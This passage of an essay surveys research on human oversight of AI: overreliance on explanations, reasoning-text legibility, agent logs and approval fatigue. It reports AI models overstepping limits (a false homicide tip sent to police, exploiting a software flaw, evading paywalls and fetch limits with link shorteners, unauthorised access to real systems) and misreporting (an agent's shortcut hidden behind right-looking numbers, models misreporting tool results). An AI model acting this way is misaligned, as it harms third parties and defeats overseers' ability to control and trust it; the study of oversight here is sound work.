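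The same people agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was 0.30 for plain text and ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The texts averaged fewer than four steps, and each person searched only one plain text for errors, so the 95.5% is weak evidence of how well people would check hundreds of steps. But the results do show that people can be good at finding errors in a text and still disagree about which step led most directly to the answer.

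A reader checks an argument by asking whether its premises are true and whether each step follows from the ones before. This requires knowledge of the subject but not of the model. A proof can be valid even if the model guessed the result first and wrote the proof afterwards, so checking the proof doesn't show what caused the model's answer. To know the cause, the reader has to know what would have changed the answer.

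Suppose a model recommends a drug and a doctor can read its reasoning text. The doctor might ask whether the text gives good reasons for choosing the drug, and also what caused the model to recommend it.

| The doctor's question | What the doctor needs to know | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dose right for the patient's weight? | Whether the argument is correct | Redo the calculation |
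| Are the stated facts about the patient true? | Whether the argument is correct | Read the patient's record |
| Did the patient's ethnicity affect the recommendation? | What caused the answer | Change the ethnicity and run the model many times |
| Would the model recommend something else if the patient had kidney disease? | What caused the answer | Add the disease and run the model many times |
| Will the model make the same mistake with other patients? | What caused the mistake, or how often it happens | Test the model on many similar cases |

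Checking a model's argument may be enough when the argument settles the question, as a proof or a dose calculation can. But when the model has to weigh considerations against each other, checking the argument is not enough, because the decision can be unfair even if every statement is true.

Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and changed only the name on the CV to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. The name affected which points the model brought up. Some true statements, such as that the candidate spoke English and Spanish, often counted against the candidate. A reviewer could confirm every statement against the CV without noticing that the model would have raised different points under another name.

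### Text that is hard to read at all

A reader may be unable to check the argument in a model's reasoning text if the text is too long or too strange. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. Each time, they can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and would have no reason to record every calculation for a visitor. They could even write every number ten too high, as long as they always subtracted ten when reading it back. The analogy explains how text could be useful to a model but misleading to people, though it doesn't show how often models write this way.

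OpenAI's o3 has produced text that no ordinary reader could follow. A forum discussion, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", though one example doesn't show how common such passages are.

Reasoning text can be long and repetitive. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models. Average length ranged from 686 tokens for Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need about two minutes to read a text of the shorter length and 18 minutes for the longer, without checking anything. In the text of DeepSeek-R1 and two other models, 16–31% of sentences closely repeated an earlier one. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026),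 which describes an interactive display for finding errors, complained that long reasoning text was repetitive and had no summary.

Shorter reasoning text is not necessarily easier to use. Roytburg and colleagues gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and tested whether they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models whose reasoning they tested, and it wrote fairly concisely, but its text ranked eleventh for helping the weaker models. A strong model can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. The readers in this study were models, so it is only indirect evidence about human overseers.

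Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked groups of 25 people to rate one of four kinds of text about questions of timing, such as which events overlapped. DeepSeek-R1's text scored 3.46 out of 5 for how easily people could follow each step, while short correct explanations generated by a program scored 4.84. People also found DeepSeek-R1's text much more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.31). Yet three of the four models that the researchers trained on these texts were most accurate when trained on DeepSeek-R1's. Developers who choose reasoning text only for how well it trains a model may therefore choose text that people struggle to follow.

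Long reasoning text can also make people worse at the task they are using the AI for. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems of the kind used in law-school admission tests, with help from an AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and others saw the full reasoning before the answer. When the AI was an open model that wrote at length, people who saw the full reasoning did worse than people who saw only the answer. The summaries did not improve performance, but they made people trust the AI more. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done.

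## Why explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers

After reading an explanation, an overseer still has to decide whether to accept the AI system's output. The overseer can err by accepting a wrong output, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting a correct one, which is called underreliance.

Researchers usually measure overreliance as a share:

overreliance = (wrong outputs accepted) / (all wrong outputs)

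To calculate the share of wrong outputs that people accept, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they use questions with known answers or plant the errors themselves. A low share doesn't prove good judgement, because someone who rejected everything would score zero. The figure is informative only when compared with the share of right outputs that people accept.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers to yes-or-no questions, half of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. These numbers are invented:

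| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 50) | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 50) | 20 | 25 |
| Good decisions (out of 100) | 65 | 65 |

With explanations, the reviewer accepts five more right answers and five more wrong ones, and is no better at telling them apart.

If 80 of the 100 answers were right and the reviewer accepted the same percentages, good decisions would rise from 68 to 74. The reviewer's judgement would be just as poor as before, and accepting every answer would give 80 good decisions. An experiment with an accurate AI can therefore make explanations look useful when they only make people more likely to accept whatever the AI says.

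### Matching the AI to the people

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

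They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from law-school admission tests. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

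On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the invented table.

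When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most participants could have judged those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

Replacing the software's highlighted phrases with convincing ones that a researcher picked by hand did not make people more accurate, although they liked the explanations more.

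### Thinking before seeing the advice

People who see an answer straight away may never form a view of their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think first, called cognitive forcing. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

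Some people saw the AI's advice immediately. People in the cognitive forcing groups had to answer first and could then change their answers, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. When the advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing groups and 49% for people with no AI on the same meals. Cognitive forcing thus recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

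No group in the experiment saw the advice without an explanation, so it's unclear how much the explanations contributed to the fall from 49% to 8%. The wrong advice alone may have caused most of it. Forcing brought no overall gain. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without, so forcing probably made them slightly less accurate when the advice was good.

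Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, however, they gave average ratings of 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, which is not a significant difference. Better evidence is that people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

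On the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. An organisation that relies on forcing may therefore mostly help overseers who were already the most inclined to check.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking an answer against the benefits. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer. On this view, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking much easier.

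Five studies tested this with 731 people in total, using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In the first study, highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but not in the small or medium ones. In the second study, some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They overrelied about as much as people who got no explanation. The directions contained all the information needed to check the answer, but using them took too much work.

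People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. In the most extreme version of the explanation, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. But only 15 people saw this version, and a program that could tell when the path crossed a wall could simply have rejected the answer.

The mazes were also a favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. When a model recommends the wrong drug, its explanation may contain only true statements but omit the fact that rules the drug out.

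### Do explanations help only when people can check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to the model's calculation. For example, a path through a maze is useful because a person can check it, even if the AI found the exit by some other method.

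Highlighting part of a text helps people check some AI answers much more than others. If an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If it labels a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader has confirmed very little, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The highlighted sentence would then make a wrong answer seem plausible.

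An explanation can also be bad when the answer is right. A reader who rejects the answer because of the explanation makes a mistake, and a reader who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not clearly produce this result in any of the other 24. In three of those, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the person and the AI together did do better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

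The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the boundary is debatable. They count written arguments about trivia questions as checkable and written arguments about law-school logic questions as not, although a careful reader can test a logical argument without any outside information. They do describe checkability as a matter of degree, which makes the thesis more realistic but harder to refute. If a critic finds a checkable explanation that didn't help, a defender can always reply that it wasn't checkable enough.

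The maze studies support a narrower version of this claim. The highlighted path let people check the answer in mazes of every size, but it reduced overreliance only where it saved a lot of work. Being able to check an answer is therefore not enough to reduce overreliance. In the meal experiment, people given the same explanation caught more errors if they had to think first, so an overseer's performance also depends on when they see the advice.

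Fok and Weld also question the usual measure of overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when people follow whichever can be expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI's. This is a fairer way to judge a person's strategy, but an organisation that employs overseers to prevent harm still needs to count the wrong outputs they let through, even if each decision was sensible.

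### When people and AI do better together

Individual experiments can mislead, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an AI, which is also an overseer's position. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on a common scale, which apart from a small correction is

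*g* = (average score together − average score of the better partner alone) / (standard deviation of the scores)

A *g* of −0.5 means that the pair scored half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) below the better partner working alone.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better alone, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).

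Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. They cite an experiment that used the same setup for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 69%.

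On average, explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Pairs showed a loss in performance when they had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as people do when they accept or reject an output. They showed an apparent gain when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), although this gain by itself could be due to chance.

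The experiments measured task performance, usually accuracy. An organisation may have good reasons to keep a person in charge even if accuracy falls slightly, such as a legal duty or a need to catch rare but disastrous errors that barely affect the average.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so individual entries may be wrong, but the overall pattern matches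 the earlier one, though the two analyses share hardly any studies.

The new analysis reached a different result on explanations. Gains over people working alone were larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. One possible reason is that language models explain themselves more usefully than older systems did. But gains would also be larger if explanations merely made people accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were, as in the invented example with 80 right answers. The studies with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

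The loss that occurs when the AI is better at the task than its human partner is a problem for oversight, because AI systems now outperform most people on a growing number of tasks. Overseers will more often have to judge answers they could not have produced themselves.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Experiments with language models mostly confirm that explanations make people more likely to agree with a model's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers. They also showed them a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants saw that answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

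| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the right answers accepted and the wrong answers rejected. People did badly throughout because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with much weaker AI. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction.

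The benefit of sources fits Fok and Weld's thesis, since a source gives people something to check. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain some of that gap. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which an overseer can't take for granted.

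People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves, but they still accepted 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and they were for different questions than the consistent ones, so the questions may account for part of the difference. A model that learns to write more consistently without becoming more accurate would remove this warning sign.

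### Arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of text on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school, so they could follow the text but could rarely solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong.

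People who saw only the answer barely distinguished right from wrong, accepting 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With an explanation in favor of the answer, those figures rose to 74.0% and 58.0%. With arguments for and against the answer, people accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones. Only this format clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, each by several points.

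With the model's full reasoning text, people accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones. According to the abstract, reasoning text increases acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in these figures it increased acceptance only of right answers. This is a better result than Fernandes and colleagues found with logic problems, where long reasoning text made people do worse. However, each group had only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven decisions, and differences this small may be due to chance.

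The result also depends on the measure. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)

Every kind of explanation did better than none on false trust, because people accepted more right answers. False trust was 47.3% with the answer alone and 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, even though people who saw the one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers. Overreliance is the more informative figure if a wrong answer can cause serious harm.

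### Showing the model's doubts

Showing people how confident a model is seems a natural remedy. Bansal and colleagues found that this worked about as well as explanations, after they had adjusted the review model's confidence scores to match how often it was right. Language models, however, often give wrong answers in confident language. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a model's answers. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, and some saw a red tint on each word where the model's uncertainty was high.

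The tinted words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked less themselves, such as by searching the web, and seem to have used the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers did not select the model's scores for quality, so better scores might have helped.

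How an AI words its doubt also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal remark about uncertainty did.

### What people find helpful

Cognitive forcing can still reduce overreliance when the AI is a language model. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing prompts on plans an AI had written for a writing task. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding to people's mental effort, but users thought a prompt with "what if" questions was more helpful.

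Palod and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked participants whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards.

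## Why agents are harder to supervise than single answers

When a model answers a question, the overseer has one output to judge, and a wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. An agent takes actions itself, and may run dozens of commands before it reports a result. An overseer who looks only at the result can miss a bad step or find it too late to undo it.

### From goal to plan to execution

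In the "goal-plan-execution gap" that Passi and Singh describe, the agent may turn the user's goal into the wrong plan or carry out a good plan wrongly. Either mistake can happen without producing anything that looks like an error.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases where Claude Code, the company's coding agent, misread a user's goal. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same program). The agent looked up the branches on a shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Each command was reasonable given the agent's interpretation, so an overseer could recognise the mistake only by knowing what the user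 had wanted.

Longer instructions would help, but they take work to write. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists debated how much to tell an agent about a task. A short prompt left the agent to fill in parts of the method itself, but writing a very detailed one meant doing much of the work the scientists wanted to hand over. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but cost more to run with the detailed one.

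An agent can make mistakes while carrying out a correct plan. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent has to label when a fruit fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging in a video. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent has to line them up with a second file that records when the fly walks. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If the agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible. Reviewing the plan beforehand would not have caught the error.

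### Longer to read than to run

To catch such mistakes, an overseer can read the record of what the agent did. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues studied how hard this is in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), using Magentic-One, a team of five agents. One agent plans and gives instructions, and the others browse the web, read files, and write and run code. They asked the team which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, and got the answer wrong (it is Honolulu and Braintree, Massachusetts). They also gave a wrong answer to a question about a 1977 baseball player, after 71 messages and 6,368 words.

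A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 30 minutes to read the log for the question about presidents. Epperson and colleagues do not report how long the agents took, but *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of Magentic-One on what appears to be the same question. That run failed after 13 minutes and 20 steps, so reading the log would take more than twice as long as the run. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different runs, and it leaves out the time needed to check any of the web pages the agents visited.

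Developers now leave agents running for hours. If reading a log took about 2.25 times as long as the run itself, someone would need about 18 hours to read the log of an eight-hour run.

Epperson and colleagues gave the two logs to six people who had backgrounds in computer science and knew the right answers. They had 15 minutes for each log and spent about 10 of them reading before they tried to fix anything. Eight other people then received a list of the errors the first group had found, along with a tool for editing the agents' messages and restarting from any point. After half an hour, only two of them had got the agents to give the right answer.

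An overseer also can't prepare one checklist for a given question, because the agents may answer it in different ways. Zhang and colleagues describe three plans for the question about presidents. To locate each birthplace, the agents could rely on the model's memory, search the web, or write a program to look it up. In one run they searched the web but stopped early because the searches had become long and repetitive. An overseer would have to check for wrong locations if the agents relied on memory, and for missing cities if they stopped searching early.

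### A right number from a wrong method

Overseers who don't have time to read the agent's log may check the result instead. Passi and Singh describe a case where this failed. The laboratory had filmed a group of fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The scientists expected it to calculate each fly's average speed in each condition, then average those results across the group.

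The agent produced a tidy file with numbers in the range the scientists had set as correct, so at first they believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used the numbers from one fly, for which it had plenty of data, for the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

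Suppose five flies speed up by 6, 4, 9, 0 and 6 millimetres a second when the light comes on. The average is 5, and the test accepts anything from 4 to 6. An agent that used only one fly instead of averaging all five would pass with three of them. With the fourth fly, it would report that the light had no effect. Even if it passed, its answer would hide how much the flies differed, which a scientist needs to know before drawing a conclusion from the average.

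The scientists were testing the agent, so they already knew the right numbers and had a reason to examine its steps. Someone who uses an agent to analyse new data has no known answer to check the result against, so they are even less likely to notice such a shortcut. Passi and Singh's fieldwork does not show how often agents take these shortcuts.

### Actions noticed weeks or months later

When an agent can act outside its own files, it may do harm before anyone reviews its actions. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts,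 entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model sent a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable, although their system had marked the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it.

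Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and several others. Claude models also used a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

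Anyone who read the tip alongside the web page before the model sent it could have seen what was wrong and stopped it, without understanding the model's calculation. But the model was working through web pages automatically, and nobody was reading along.

A more serious incident went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a security test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and reported three in July. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the January incident only in August.

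Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years, so a company checking records on this scale has to rely on an AI to read them.

### Approving without looking

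If an agent has to ask before it acts, overseers can learn about an action in time to stop it. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's post on auto mode says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

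A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. If 97 out of 100 requests are safe, a perfect overseer will approve 97% of requests. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they evidently do object to some things, although people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work with the agent. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in the request on the screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

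Fatigue may not explain all of that fall, because the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would do them less harm than in their own code. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the commands were meant to be obvious, and people who missed six out of seven of them seem unlikely to do well with subtle ones.

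Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again before running commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions begin with the checks turned off.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked on plans with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards. They found the agents' code hard to review and relied on shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that these developers also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

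Both shortcuts would have failed in the fruit-fly laboratory. The agent that used a single fly passed its test, and reading a plan would not have revealed that labels would end up one frame out of place. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is understandable if reading a log takes longer than the run. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

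### The irony of automation

Approval fatigue may pass after a break, but an overseer can also lose skills more permanently. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As machines take over routine work, their operators get less practice and lose track of what the machines are doing, yet they still have to step in when a machine fails. These failures tend to happen in the unusual cases that demand the most skill.

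Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens people's ability to supervise them, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who mostly approves an agent's code writes less code, and so becomes worse at judging it. A beginner who starts out with agents may never learn to judge code at all.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI over long periods lost skills or thought less critically, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were not supervising agents, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone spots mistakes. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were worried about losing their understanding of their own code. They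 may well be right, but the survey did not test their understanding.

Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that tested people's skills before and after months of supervising agents. They also conflate supervising with delegating in their slogan. A developer who stops writing code may get worse at writing it, but at least practises checking if they review the agent's code carefully. If skills do decline, it may be because people have handed over the work, and those who never look at the result could lose the most skill.

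Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could make agents harder to supervise, because developers often train models on human feedback. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a confident, easy-to-skim summary, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries over careful work. An agent might even learn which failures people tend to miss. They present this as a possibility and do not report measurements of it.

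### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. If they do, designers who treat today's difficulties as permanent would be designing for a temporary problem.

They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan, which is much harder to keep track of. They add that more and more people report trouble staying attentive, and argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. They also cite a finding that training models to reason better makes them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool returned.

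Reports that people struggle to stay attentive do little to answer the objection, since people would struggle even if the problem were temporary. The difference between judging a result and authorising an action is a better reply, but it shows only that adapting will be harder, not that people will fail to adapt. The figures from Claude Code suggest that people are already adapting, partly by checking less. Checking less may be sensible for someone working on a private project with a backup, but it does not make them a better overseer.

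Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Even so, fewer errors may get through if the agent improves enough. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the overseer catches half of them, so 50 get through. A better agent takes only 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000, but the overseer is now out of practice and catches one in ten, so on average nine get through. The overseer now stops only one dangerous action in every 10,000 actions, down from 50, so an organisation that counts on that person to prevent a rare disaster has very little protection.

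## Whether supervision needs understanding

Passengers judge an airline by its safety record without knowing any aerodynamics, and managers supervise employees without knowing how brains work. If that is enough for airlines and employees, an overseer may not need to follow an AI system's reasoning either.

### People are opaque too

Lipton remarked that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue similarly in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people demand too much of automated systems because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Judges give reasons for their sentences, and nobody asks them to describe the neurons involved. On this view, an AI system that gives reasons of the same kind should be acceptable too.

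The argument assumes that people supervise one another well enough without seeing each other's thinking, which isn't always true. An employer can reject candidates because of their ethnicity while giving respectable reasons. Researchers have exposed this by sending out matched applications that differ only in the name.

It also assumes that a model's stated reasons are about as good a guide to its behaviour as a person's. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. A diligent citizen can in principle follow even a difficult 200-page opinion by a judge, because judge and citizen have the same kind of mind. The paper is about a hypothetical superintelligent agent, but the problem seems to arise already. Levy and colleagues found that people did barely better than guessing when asked which of a model's earlier sentences its later ones depended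 on.

Organisations also know a lot about the people they employ. A hospital can check a new doctor's exam results, watch the doctor work and draw on long experience of what beginners get wrong. If a thousand hospitals install the same model, the same mistake may occur in all of them, whereas their doctors make different mistakes.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should have to follow every step of a calculation before relying on it, since no human decision-maker meets that standard. But this doesn't show that a model's reasons deserve as much weight as a colleague's.

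### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies patients' moods. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, while a careful trial can establish that a treatment works even if its mechanism is unknown. He concludes that hospitals should prefer an accurate, well-tested AI system to a less accurate one that they can explain.

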